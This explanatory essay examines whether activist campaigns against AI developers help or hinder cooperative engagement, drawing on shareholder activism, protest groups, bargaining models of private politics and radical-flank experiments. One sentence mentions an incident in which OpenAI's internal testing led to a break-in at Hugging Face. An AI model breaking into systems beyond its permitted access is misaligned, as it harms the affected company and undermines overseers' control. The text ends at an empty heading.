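# Do activist campaigns against AI developers help or hinder cooperative engagement?

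## Who presses AI developers, and how

AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Much of what they do about the dangers of their own systems rests on safety commitments, which are promises about how a company will test, disclose, restrict or pause its AI systems. For example, a company may promise to test a new model for certain dangerous abilities before release, publish the results, or hold the model back if the results are bad. Companies at first made these commitments voluntarily and could change them at will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, now requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and stick to them (Fortune, 2026), though the companies still write the frameworks themselves.

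Investors, campaign groups and the companies' own staff press AI developers to make better promises and to keep the ones they have already made. Some use engagement, meaning dialogue in which an investor or organisation asks a company to change and keeps working with it. Others run campaigns, meaning organised public pressure. A concession is any change the company then makes in the direction that either of them asked for, whatever its reasons. An investor who has spent a year getting to know a company's policy staff may welcome a public campaign or want it to stop, and people have long disagreed about which reaction makes more sense.

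### The means of pressure

The methods differ mostly in how hostile they are, and private meetings are the friendliest. SHARE, a Canadian non-profit that talks to companies on behalf of institutional investors, wants boards to take charge of AI risk and companies to check whether their AI harms human rights. In *Investor Advocacy on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, SHARE staff members Makinde and Lee say that such talks contributed to several changes. Open Text, a Canadian software company, added oversight of AI risk to its audit committee's charter, and Lightspeed, which sells payment and sales software, amended its own committee charters for the same purpose. These are modest changes on paper, neither company trains frontier models, and the account comes from the organisation that held the talks.

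Investors make requests of companies in letters, often with many signatories. The World Benchmarking Alliance convenes a coalition on ethical AI that presses companies to publish the principles they apply to AI. In 2025, the coalition had 64 investors and 14 civil society collaborators.

If letters fail, an investor can file a shareholder proposal, a request that shareholders vote on at the company's annual meeting. The result usually does not bind the company, even if the proposal passes. Makinde and Lee count about 55 proposals on AI in the United States and Canada across 2024 and 2025. In 2024, Open MIC, a non-profit that organises shareholders of media and technology companies, and the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta for yearly reports on the misinformation that their generative AI produces or spreads. Investors can also withdraw a proposal in return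 for an agreement, as the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, did after filing proposals for AI transparency reports at Disney and Comcast. Shareholder proposals are limited as a way to press AI developers, because at some of them founders with extra voting rights can outvote everyone else, and others have had no public shareholders. Anthropic listed its shares only in November 2026, and OpenAI has reportedly put off its listing until 2027, according to Africanews' *US* (2026).

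Some groups press developers by publicly grading them, which doesn't require owning shares. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index and wants developers' safety practices to match the capabilities of their models. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI was among those that failed (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The Midas Project, an American watchdog, works similarly but also campaigns against individual companies. It wants the laggards to catch up with the better companies' current practices. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, has also graded the safety frameworks that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul, but he told readers not to take the grades too seriously because they were one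 opinionated reading of the documents.

Open letters are hard to place on the scale because they can come from people friendly to the companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published one that called on companies to pause training the largest models. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That letter addressed the companies at most indirectly. One critic, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky, saw bad faith in it. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote, as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

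Boycotts target a company's income. QuitGPT, which urges people to give up OpenAI's ChatGPT, is the best-known example, and its members have also joined street marches, according to Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself*. Institutional customers matter too. In the discussion of The Midas Project's launch, Johnston, whose background is in animal advocacy, pointed out that animal groups had done especially well against catering firms because a single hospital or university could take a contract worth millions elsewhere.

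Protest groups also press developers, though their aims are rather different. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, wants a worldwide halt to the training of the most powerful general models. PauseAI (2024) proposed a treaty under which an international agency would have to approve large training runs. Its leaders see protests mainly as a way to reach politicians. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe the group's protests as signals of how many voters care and how seriously. Stop the AI Race, which the former AI researcher Michaël Trazzi organises, targets executives. It wants the head of every major developer to make a conditional pause pledge, a public promise to pause if every other major developer "credibly does the same". About 400 people marched for this pledge in San Francisco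 on 11 July 2026, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). By September the same organisers were also asking the city to declare an AI emergency and the companies' employees to resign, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026).

One person can hold a hunger strike, using the prospect of bad publicity to press a company. Elliot Callender, who began one outside Anthropic in November 2026, said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to go on for forty days or more (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*).

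Stop AI goes furthest of these groups, calling for an end to the development of such systems and blocking developers' doors. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after falling out with PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate PauseAI US, told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, "I kicked them out." On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stop AI members sat down in front of the company's entrance and police arrested four of them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*. Another group had held a rally at the same building earlier that day without blocking anything. Both PauseAI and Stop AI condemned the attempted firebombing of the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026 and said that the suspect had never been a member.

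Some groups put little direct pressure on the companies. ControlAI, a British organisation whose mission, according to Longterm Wiki, is to prevent the development of artificial superintelligence, holds no demonstrations. Its main success so far has been getting members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Political scientists use the term "private politics" for attempts to change a company by pressing it directly, whereas ControlAI works mostly through law. PauseAI does both, which makes it harder to tell what its protests have achieved.

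### What cooperation offers and what it costs

A group on good terms with a developer can get things that a march won't bring it. It may test a model before release, when the company can still fix faults. It may also learn the company's plans in advance, comment on draft policies, and get a sentence changed in a document that governs the company's behavior for years. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits safety researchers inside the developers with winning a significant share of computing power for research on keeping AI under control. It also credits government insiders with testing and transparency rules, some of which the next US administration scrapped.

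The drawbacks of cooperation are less visible. A group that depends on a company's goodwill or money has a reason to criticize it less, so The Midas Project refuses donations from the companies it monitors and from their leaders. Early access often comes with a duty of confidentiality, so the group may learn something alarming and be unable to tell anyone. The company also gets to use the group's name. Campaigners use the term "safetywashing" for visible safety work that makes a company look careful while it carries on as before. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the climate movement had learned decades ago not to trust industry, and that some people in AI safety still sort developers into good and bad.

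Not every group can choose between campaigning and talking with a developer. Before its first campaign, against the coding start-up Cognition, The Midas Project emailed the company to ask whether it assessed the risks of its product, and got no reply. A campaign cannot do much damage to dialogue with a company that will not talk.

### The two claims

One side argues that pressure gives a company a reason to deal with moderates. A company can easily put off a polite request for a written safety policy when ignoring it has no consequences. Agreeing is much more attractive when refusal could bring a bad headline or a lost contract, and more so when the people asking are plainly more reasonable than those blocking the entrance. Trazzi thinks that a one-day protest gives a company nothing to worry about, and that pressure comes from turning up every day and "actually being annoying", as he told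 Transformer. Johnston argues that most customers already think AI development should proceed more carefully, so a campaign only has to connect that opinion to a particular company's name.

The other side argues that pressure makes companies defensive and less willing to talk. In this view, executives under attack call their lawyers, share less, and begin to see all their critics as one hostile group. The writer Anton Leicht warns that a mass movement ties serious organisations to "perceived crackpot protesters". In February 2025, for example, a Stop AI protester climbed on stage at a conference and called Neil Buddy Shah a murderer, according to Transformer. Shah chaired Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its public mission, so he was the kind of person a moderate group would want to talk to.

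Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, thinks radicals can help everyone working on an issue by raising its profile, or tarnish the whole movement, especially if they turn violent. Researchers call this the radical flank effect. The concept does not establish which outcome occurs at AI companies, or how often.

### How to tell help from hindrance

"Help" and "hinder" need definitions that an outsider can check, and a good first test is whether the company made a commitment. In January 2026, a Bloomberg journalist asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about a collective pause. According to Financial Express, he replied "I think so", which expresses an opinion but does not commit the company to a pause. Trazzi himself rightly insists that an executive who "expects" to do something has not committed to it.

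A promise to pause if the others "credibly" do so is imprecise, because it doesn't specify who the others are or who decides what is credible. The threshold in PauseAI's proposal is more precise. It covers, among other things, any model whose training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Even people who dispute that number can find out whether a company has crossed it.

A campaign achieves very little if it wins a promise that the company drops a year later. But whether a company kept its promise takes longer to learn than whether it made one, and gets much less press. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with the release of a model. The group has also alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework, and with it California law, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in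 February 2026. Neither a campaigner's allegation nor a company's assurance is enough to establish whether the company kept its commitments.

The last two measures concern the relationship between developers and outsiders. One is whether outsiders gained or lost access, in the form of meetings, early models or just replies, and the other is whether the company retaliated. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that the hunger strikes of September 2025 outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind got plenty of press coverage but no response from either company. In 2025 OpenAI served subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, on at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, according to Futurism, citing NBC News. Whether this was retaliation depends on OpenAI's motive, which the two sides dispute. Johnston says the subpoena he received demanded his group's communications with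 journalists and lawmakers. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered that the company was gathering evidence for its lawsuit with Elon Musk and wanted to know whether competitors were behind the groups, according to The Decoder.

### Why timing does not prove cause

A group that campaigns for a promise will naturally claim credit if the company makes it. In announcing one of its marches, Stop The AI Race wrote that Hassabis said in January 2026 he was open to a conditional pause, and that this had been the main demand of its protest at Google DeepMind the previous September. Both claims are true. But he spoke four months after the protest, in answer to a journalist's question, and he may have held that view for years. Showing that the protest caused the remark would require knowing what he would have said without it.

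Often a third factor explains both the campaign and the concession. In the summer of 2026, marches grew, and so did talk of a slowdown among the developers themselves. Axios attributed the momentum to unsettling leaps in what the models could do. Fortune (2026) pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's internal testing led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident seems to have alarmed people inside and outside the industry. News of that kind prompts protests and worries executives at the same time, so marches and talk of a slowdown would increase together even if neither influenced the other.

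Campaigners also choose their targets, which distorts any count of wins. Johnston explained that he had picked Cognition partly because it was "small enough that they can't afford to ignore this". That is a sensible strategy, but a win there would be little evidence of how OpenAI would respond. The bias can also run the other way. A group that goes public only after a company has ignored its emails will face the most stubborn companies, and its campaigns will look less effective than they are.

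The effect of private dialogue is also hard to establish. The investor coalition on ethical AI reported that more companies were disclosing their principles and that this "correlated with" its efforts, rightly stopping short of claiming causation. It added that some companies had acknowledged that the coalition enabled their decision to publish or sped it up. Such testimony is better evidence than timing alone, but companies have reasons to be gracious to their shareholders, and speeding up a decision is a smaller effect than causing it.

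A campaign that gets no response has not necessarily failed. Insulate Britain, a group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, was unpopular and said it had not reached its goals. Researchers at Social Change Lab nonetheless credit it with raising the profile of the issue, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. That credit is debatable, because British energy prices were rising steeply at about the same time and also gave people a reason to think about insulation. Comparing companies that campaigners pressed with similar companies they left alone would help separate the effect of campaigning from other causes, but campaigners have left few AI developers alone. Between March and July 2026, Stop the AI Race marched on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

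## Bargaining models of when pressure leads to agreement

Economists model a campaign as a bargain in which the campaigners can make both threats and offers. They use these models to work out the conditions under which pressure would help or damage dialogue. The formal study of private politics began with Baron's *Private Politics* (2003).

### The basic bargain

*Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier 2005, published in a journal in 2007) set out the model that later authors extended. In it, an activist group first picks a cause and a company. It then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, with a demand, a reward if the company agrees and some harm if it refuses. The reward might be public praise, a seal of approval or a promise to leave the company alone. The harm might be a boycott, demonstrations, attacks on individual executives, or a campaign to discourage students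 from working there, which would worry an AI developer that depends on scarce researchers.

The company concedes if complying would reduce its profit by no more than the harm and the reward added together. The group knows this and raises its demand until the company is only just willing to accept. Even when it agrees, the company therefore ends up worse off than if there had been no campaign, so executives who resent a campaign may have good reason. Baron and Diermeier compare the arrangement to extortion.

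A threat works only if the company believes it, and campaigns are expensive. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group, expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, although it could see early on that it was unlikely to gain much. By persisting, RAN showed the next company that it would not give up, even if the campaign looks wasteful taken alone. Campaign groups can build a reputation for persistence more easily than companies can, because a group runs many campaigns and most companies face few.

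### A worked example

Suppose that campaigners want an AI developer to let outsiders test each new model before release. Let c be the cost of complying, h the harm that a successful campaign would do, p the chance that the campaign does that harm, and r the value to the company of good relations with the people asking. The company concedes if

c ≤ p × h + r

This is a simplified version of Baron and Diermeier's condition. They instead use p for the chance that a company is open to pressure at all. Any unit works, such as millions of dollars.

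Suppose c is 10, h is 30 and r is 2. A moderate group working alone poses little threat, so p is 0.2. The expected harm is 6, the reward brings the total to 8, and the company refuses. Then a radical group begins its own campaign and p rises to 0.35. The expected harm is now 10.5, the total is 12.5, and the company concedes. The moderate group gets an agreement without changing its request or its tone. With these values, the company concedes once p reaches about 0.27. Without the radical group, the moderates could also have reached agreement by asking for something that cost 8, or by making their endorsement worth 4.

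Opponents of campaigning would object that the radicals also damage the relationship. If the company breaks off talks in anger, r falls to zero, but with p at 0.35 the company still concedes, though barely. If the radicals had raised p only to 0.3, the total would have been 11 with the relationship intact and 9 without it, so the moderates would have lost their agreement because of the quarrel. A campaign therefore harms dialogue most when it angers executives without threatening them much.

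Conceding must also lower the company's risk of harm. If q is the chance that it suffers the harm even after it concedes, the condition becomes c ≤ (p − q) × h + r. With p at 0.35, the company refuses once q is above about 0.08. A group such as Stop AI, which wants development to end, has no reason to ease pressure on a developer that adopts a testing policy. If its campaign threatens the company as much after the concession as before, conceding has a cost of 10 and a reward of only 2. Such a group helps moderates only if its audience of customers, journalists or employees loses interest once the moderates are satisfied.

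| Situation, with c = 10 and h = 30 | Expected harm avoided | Reward | Total | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates alone, p = 0.2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | Refuses |
| Radicals raise p to 0.35 | 10.5 | 2 | 12.5 | Concedes |
| Radicals raise p to 0.35, talks collapse | 10.5 | 0 | 10.5 | Concedes |
| Radicals raise p to 0.3, talks collapse | 9 | 0 | 9 | Refuses |
| p = 0.35 whether or not the company concedes | 0 | 2 | 2 | Refuses |

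### Which companies campaigners attack

In Baron and Diermeier's model, the activist group doesn't know whether a company is responsive or will refuse on principle. The group spends resources on the reward only if the company agrees, and on the harm only if the company refuses. Companies that seem likely to be responsive therefore face harsher campaigns, because the group will seldom have to carry out its threat. In the version that Baron and Diermeier solve in full, the threatened harm is proportional to the chance that the company is responsive divided by the chance that it isn't. If the chance that it is responsive rises from 50% to 80%, the threatened harm quadruples, while the promised reward stays the same.

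For example, RAN targeted Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford's name was on its cars, and its chairman, Bill Ford, was thought to sympathise with environmental causes. RAN also had good grounds to criticise Ford, since its fleet had the worst fuel economy of the American carmakers and the company had abandoned a promise to improve it.

Companies can see how campaigners choose their targets, so a company that would be willing to make changes may fight lawsuits and shareholder proposals just to look tough. Baron and Diermeier count this among the perverse effects of activism. It is a strategic reason, rather than an emotional one, to think that pressure makes companies defensive.

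Campaigners can also make it easier to harm a company by pressing a secondary target, meaning one of its customers, suppliers, banks or other partners. RAN wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forests, but few shoppers dealt with Boise Cascade, so RAN pressed the copying chain Kinko's and the retailers Home Depot and Lowe's instead. Lowe's agreed before RAN ran any advertisements against it. Boise Cascade, facing the loss of those buyers, then agreed to stop the logging.

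How long a company resists depends partly on what it expects to happen after it gives in. It fights if it thinks an activist group will use a victory to demand as much as possible, but a responsive company concedes at once if the group can convincingly promise to stick to its original demand. Campaigners therefore benefit from showing restraint after a victory, provided companies know beforehand that they will.

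### Friendly and hostile groups together

The radicals in the worked example help the moderates by accident. Baron (2012), in *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics*, models companies that can respond to a threat by seeking out a friendlier group. One group threatens campaigns, while the other offers expertise or public approval. The stronger the threat, the harder companies compete to work with the friendly group. Because that group benefits from the campaign, Baron concludes that it has a reason to help pay for it.

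Baron, Neale and Rao modelled this in more detail in *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* (2016). Two firms bid for a partnership with a cooperative group, which has room for only one of them. The partnership protects the winner from the hostile group, which campaigns against the loser. If neither group has a favourite, each firm offers changes that cost it as much as the reward from the partnership plus the harm it would avoid. With a reward of 20 and a threatened harm of 30, a firm offers 50. If the threatened harm rises to 45, it offers 65. The cooperative group therefore gets as much as the hostile group could have forced out of its target, plus the value of its own endorsement, without threatening anyone.

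They then recruited people online to play the four parts in a dispute over internet privacy, and got 837 usable responses. Offers rose with the threat, though they stayed $8 to $14 below the predicted amounts. About two-thirds of the people playing the cooperative group gave resources to the hostile group's campaign. The players spent only 6 to 12 minutes on the task, and the rules guaranteed that a partnership would protect a firm. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people understand the incentive when someone explains the game to them, but weak evidence about executives. Testing whether radicals change how the public sees moderates requires separate experiments.

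Real partnerships protect companies less reliably. Staples, an office supplies chain, went back to buying from an Asian paper producer after the producer promised to preserve forests and agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor that promise. RAN still criticised Staples and protested at its shops, so q in the worked example was well above zero in this case.

Campaigners disagree about whether the same group should both work with companies and campaign against them. *Good Cop/Bad Cop*, Lyon's 2010 essay collection, has chapters on the Environmental Defense Fund, which works with companies, and on more combative groups such as Greenpeace and the Rainforest Action Network. Some groups do both. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals worked with McDonald's for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 over slaughter methods and started a public campaign against the company.

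The argument for separate groups is that each is more believable in its own role. A group with no access to lose can threaten freely, and a company can show its plans to a group that never attacks it. Companies also seem able to tell the groups apart. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* reports that when the business publisher GreenBiz surveyed its panel of firms, the results placed the Environmental Defense Fund among the "trusted partners" and RAN among "the uninvited". This is evidence against the worry that executives will treat all their critics as one enemy, at least in a field where the groups have had decades to make themselves known.

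The drawback of separate groups is that the friendly one can't call off the hostile one. A single group that both threatens and negotiates can promise to stop its campaign once it reaches an agreement, but a moderate AI safety organisation can't promise that Stop AI will do the same.

### Why campaigners ask for conditional pledges

So far, complying has cost a developer the same whatever other companies do. Suppose instead that complying alone costs 10, because rivals release their models first and take the developer's customers, but complying costs only 2 if the rivals comply too. With p back at 0.2, harm and reward total 8, so each company complies if it expects the others to comply and refuses if it expects them to refuse. An industry can therefore get stuck with every company refusing, even though all of them would accept the better outcome in which they all comply.

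A company that pledges to act only if its rivals do the same does not risk the loss of 10. Campaigners then need only enough pressure to outweigh a loss of 2, and in the example the reward from good relations outweighs that by itself. The marchers outside AI developers therefore had good reason to demand a pause that depended on the other companies, since a demand to stop alone would have met far more resistance.

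Companies that have already conceded have similar reasons to want their competitors to concede. RAN's campaign against banks that financed environmentally damaging projects began with Citigroup, which held out for three years. When Citigroup gave in, it took on costs that its competitors did not have. Its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to telephone RAN's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to make similar changes. RAN accepted. Bank of America conceded immediately, and JP Morgan Chase conceded after a year.

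Conditional pledges have two weaknesses. The first is that a pledge reveals little about the company making it if the company does not have to act until everybody has signed. An executive who is sure that one rival will never sign can win praise for the pledge without ever having to carry it out.

The other is that the cost of 2 is an assumption, and it may be badly wrong. If every other developer paused, the one that carried on could take the whole market. Complying means giving up that chance, and if the chance is worth 15, the cost of complying is highest when everyone else complies. The companies would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the others do. Which figure is closer to the truth depends largely on how quickly the others would notice cheating and resume development, which is uncertain if the pledge includes no way of checking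 compliance.

Joint pledges may also benefit companies by reducing demand for regulation. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017, *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation*) found that fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, but only when nearly every company in the industry had joined. A pledge by all AI developers might therefore weaken demand for a law, though a pledge by one probably would not. This is a risk for campaigners who regard a joint pledge as a step towards legislation.

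### Pressure when a government may step in

Baron and Diermeier's basic model leaves out the state. Egorov and Harstad (2017) add it in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*. They find that without an active regulator, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and private politics helps activists at the companies' expense. When a regulator is active, companies instead regulate themselves to head off public rules, and private politics helps them at the activists' expense. Companies can then use a voluntary policy to get weaker rules than the government would have imposed.

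In the working-paper version, Egorov and Harstad (2015) also found that a boycott makes self-regulation more likely when there is no regulator and public regulation more likely when there is one. A protest that an AI company ignores may therefore still succeed if it was aimed at legislators. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* models an industry that has the regulator on its side. In that case, activism can leave society better off because it keeps the regulator in check, even though it is wasteful and activists know less than regulators.

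AI developers fall between Egorov and Harstad's two cases. California requires the major ones to publish safety frameworks but lets them write the frameworks themselves. PauseAI wants a treaty, and a framework that satisfies legislators could make one less likely. Its interests may therefore conflict with those of a moderate group that wants a better framework.

### When silence pays

Campaigns can also discourage companies from publishing safety policies if publishing makes them more likely to be attacked. Suppose a developer loses 1 by publishing a partial safety policy and gains goodwill worth 2. If campaigners are equally likely to attack either way, it publishes. But a published policy gives critics something to quote and find fault with. If publishing raises the chance of a damaging campaign from 0.2 to 0.3, with the harm still at 30, the expected harm rises by 3 and the company does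 better by not publishing. Any increase above about 3.3 percentage points would have the same effect.

In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project argues that if campaigns use companies' candour and safety policies against them, executives will talk less about the dangers of AI and companies will publish less. He was responding to a campaign against responsible scaling policies, which set out the precautions developers will take as their models become more capable. The campaign's advertisements quoted company leaders who had admitted that AI could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston thinks that such candour is good and that even inadequate policies are worth having.

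Johnston's remedy is "a careful balance of carrots and sticks", in which campaigners praise companies that are ahead of their competitors and press those that are behind. As an example to follow, he cites a press release in which Mercy For Animals commended Popeyes for a promise on chicken welfare. Johnston doubts that its writer thought Popeyes had absolved itself. By praising Popeyes, the group showed other chains that progress would bring them some peace. If it had immediately demanded more, they would have heard, "We'll punish you even if you make progress."

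In the numerical example, campaigners could attack silent companies with probability 0.35 and keep the probability for companies that publish at 0.2. Publishing then beats silence by 5.5. Campaigners can get this result by targeting their pressure better, without reducing it.

Baron and Diermeier had reached much the same result with a formal model. A company that improves its conduct before anyone campaigns against it gains only if the activists can commit to leaving it alone afterwards, or if they turn to another company. If they can make that commitment, the company can avoid a campaign by making less than half the change that the activists would have demanded in one. If they can't, they treat the improvement as the new starting point and ask for more, so the company does better to wait. One group's commitment also doesn't bind other groups. After Starbucks made concessions to moderate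 groups, more radical ones targeted it.

The privacy experiment by Baron, Neale and Rao suggests the opposite. One of the two firms already had a basic privacy policy, and people playing the hostile group spent about $12 on average campaigning against it, compared with over $20 against the firm with no policy. But real campaigners have a tactical reason to target the firm that is more likely to give in, and the players did not, because the rules made both firms certain to give in. The result suggests that people are inclined to go easier on a company that has made some effort, but the experiment didn't test whether they would still do so when that company is also the easier target.

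People who replied to Johnston raised other objections. One suggested that campaigners would see the developers as the side that had already stopped cooperating, because the developers were building systems they themselves called dangerous. On that view, a scaling policy gives developers permission to keep building, and praising it rewards the wrong thing. Much of this dispute is about whether the policies count as progress, which can't be settled with a bargaining model. Another commenter thought AI executives would never stop communicating publicly, because that would leave the public debate to others. That is plausible for speeches but less so for detailed policies, which few people outside the field read.

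The same commenter cited the radical flank effect as a reason to apply more pressure. Johnston answered that radical action on a broader issue may make a small reform more acceptable, but this doesn't show that attacking the reform itself helps it. When he campaigned for cage-free eggs, he found that people who called the reform a scam only strengthened the belief that it was meaningless. The commenter then withdrew the comment.

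California's law has since weakened the penalty on disclosure by requiring major developers to publish a framework. Developers can still choose how much to put in it and how frankly their leaders talk.

### Whether to fight the companies

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US argued for outside pressure in 2023. She distinguished an inside game, such as taking a job at a developer or testing its models with its permission, from an outside game of protest and public persuasion. She thought people in AI safety were playing only the inside game, and that each works better with the other. She cited the animal movement, where the Good Food Institute welcomed the meat producer Tyson Foods' investment in cultivated meat while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson. She also pointed to the Alignment Research Center, which tested models for dangerous abilities and had to worry that developers might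 refuse it access. With enough public pressure, she argued, the companies might beg for its evaluations.

That is very close to Baron's account of threatened companies competing for a friendly partner, and the model supports it provided the partnership brings relief. The model also shows why outsiders need insiders. Elmore wants an indefinite worldwide pause, but a company that paused alone would lose more than any protest group could threaten to take from it. Someone has to make a smaller demand if the pressure is to produce an agreement in the meantime. Elmore also worries that companies will capture the insiders, a risk the model understates. In the model, firms compete for the cooperative group by offering better conduct, but real companies can also offer jobs, money and access, which may persuade the group to ask for less.

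Scott Alexander explained in 2022 why people in AI safety had mostly avoided such a fight. Some had helped found or fund the leading developers, and others worked there. The companies paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. Open hostility would put that at risk and alienate the AI researchers the safety field hoped to recruit. Above all, he thought shaming would work best on DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, the lead might pass to Facebook or to China, where he expected developers to take less care.

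His point about shame matches Baron and Diermeier's finding that responsive companies attract the harshest campaigns. His point about the lead exposes a gap in their model, which measures activists' success by the conduct of the company they target. If the dangerous work moves to a less careful rival, the campaign has won its demand without reducing the danger. Conditional pledges are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the less careful rivals sign them.

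The case for relying on goodwill is weaker. In the worked example, a company that faces no threat agrees only to measures that cost it 2 or less. For a rich company, funding a safety team may well fall within that limit, but delaying a profitable model probably doesn't. Cooperation could still achieve more by changing what executives want, because leaders who care about safety will give up more for it. Alexander's strategy depends on that kind of persuasion, and Elmore doubts it will achieve much.

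### Trust, ideology and repeated dealings

Trust connects harm and reward, although the arithmetic treats them as separate quantities, so that a group can raise one without changing the other. A developer that expects its test results to appear in a campaign will stop sharing them, which worsens both the friendly group's advice and its relationship with the developer.

Ideology appears in Baron and Diermeier's model only as a fixed chance that a company will refuse on principle. Real campaigns can change that chance by turning a practical question into a matter of pride. Activists also act on principle, and Baron and Diermeier note that some people enjoy confrontation or see an arrest as a badge of courage. Such people lose little by carrying out a threat, so their threats are believable, but their promises to stop are harder to believe.

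The basic model also covers only a single encounter, but campaigners and developers meet repeatedly. Johnston compares their dealings to a repeated game in which campaigners should cooperate while a company behaves well and attack only when it doesn't. RAN and Citigroup ended up with something similar after three hostile years. The bank agreed to send RAN confidential quarterly reports on how it was carrying out their agreement. RAN promised not to criticise the bank without telling it first, and the bank promised to tell RAN before breaking its own environmental policies. No court could enforce any of this, and RAN had failed to get the approval of Citigroup's board. If either side cheated, the other could only go back to what it had been doing before.

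## Experiments on how radical groups affect moderate ones

In the bargaining models, a radical group helps a moderate one by making refusal more harmful to a company. Radicals may also change what other people think of the moderates. This radical flank effect is positive if the radicals' actions bring moderate groups more support or access, and negative if they reduce either. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines a group as radical if outsiders find its aims, language or tactics less legitimate than those of other groups in the same movement. The same group can therefore seem radical to executives and moderate to committed activists.

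The sociologist Herbert Haines took the idea from the American civil rights movement. He studied donations to seven of its major organisations during the 1950s and 1960s, according to Waging Nonviolence (2022). He found that white donors had given more to moderate organisations such as the NAACP, although many people believed that militant groups had provoked a white backlash. He counted Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference among the more radical groups, according to Social Change Lab's summary of his work.

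Donations are a demanding measure of support, but they can't show whether radical tactics increased support for moderates or support for moderates led to the radical tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* that a group may turn to radical tactics because a moderate rival is already winning most of the public's attention. In that case, the radicals would not have caused the moderates' success.

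### Radical tactics and radical aims

To get round this problem, Simpson and colleagues made up the groups and randomly assigned people to read different descriptions of them. In their first experiment, 1,116 people recruited online read about two animal rights groups. The first group wanted either better conditions on farms or a complete end to eating animals, depending on the version. Its members either marched and held teach-ins, or blocked traffic, kept people out of meat producers' offices and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails, with some advocating violence. Everyone then read the same description of the second group, which held peaceful demonstrations.

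The second experiment had 1,656 participants and focused on climate groups. Simpson and colleagues registered their hypotheses beforehand. This time the radicals damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

In both experiments, people supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics. Average support rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the first and from 69.3 to 73.2 out of 100 in the second. Both increases are small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. About 54% of the time, a randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would support the moderate group more than a randomly chosen participant who had not.

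The other group's aims mattered much less:

| The other group | Support for the moderates, animal rights (out of 7) | Support for the moderates, climate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical aims had no reliable effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Radical tactics helped the moderates less when the group using them also had radical aims. The gain shrank from 0.42 to 0.05 in the animal rights experiment and from 5.1 to 2.6 in the climate one. Those differences could be due to chance, but they may matter for Stop AI, which combines a radical aim with blockades. If the results carry over to AI, PauseAI, which has a radical aim but keeps to lawful protest, does little to make other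 AI safety groups look reasonable by comparison.

Simpson and colleagues explain the gain as a contrast effect. A group that organises petitions seems less extreme next to people throwing stones, so readers identify with it more, which leads them to support it more. The data fit this explanation, but the researchers measured these attitudes without varying each one independently, so people may also have identified with the group because they already supported it. The effect did not depend on whether people were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

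Participants were likely to contrast the two groups because they read about them within minutes of each other, under different names, and nobody told them that the groups were connected. Simpson and colleagues think that with more time in between, people might carry their dislike of the radicals over to the moderates. They also expect the benefit to the moderates to shrink, and perhaps to reverse, if opponents persuade the public that the two groups are the same.

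### What extreme protest costs the movement

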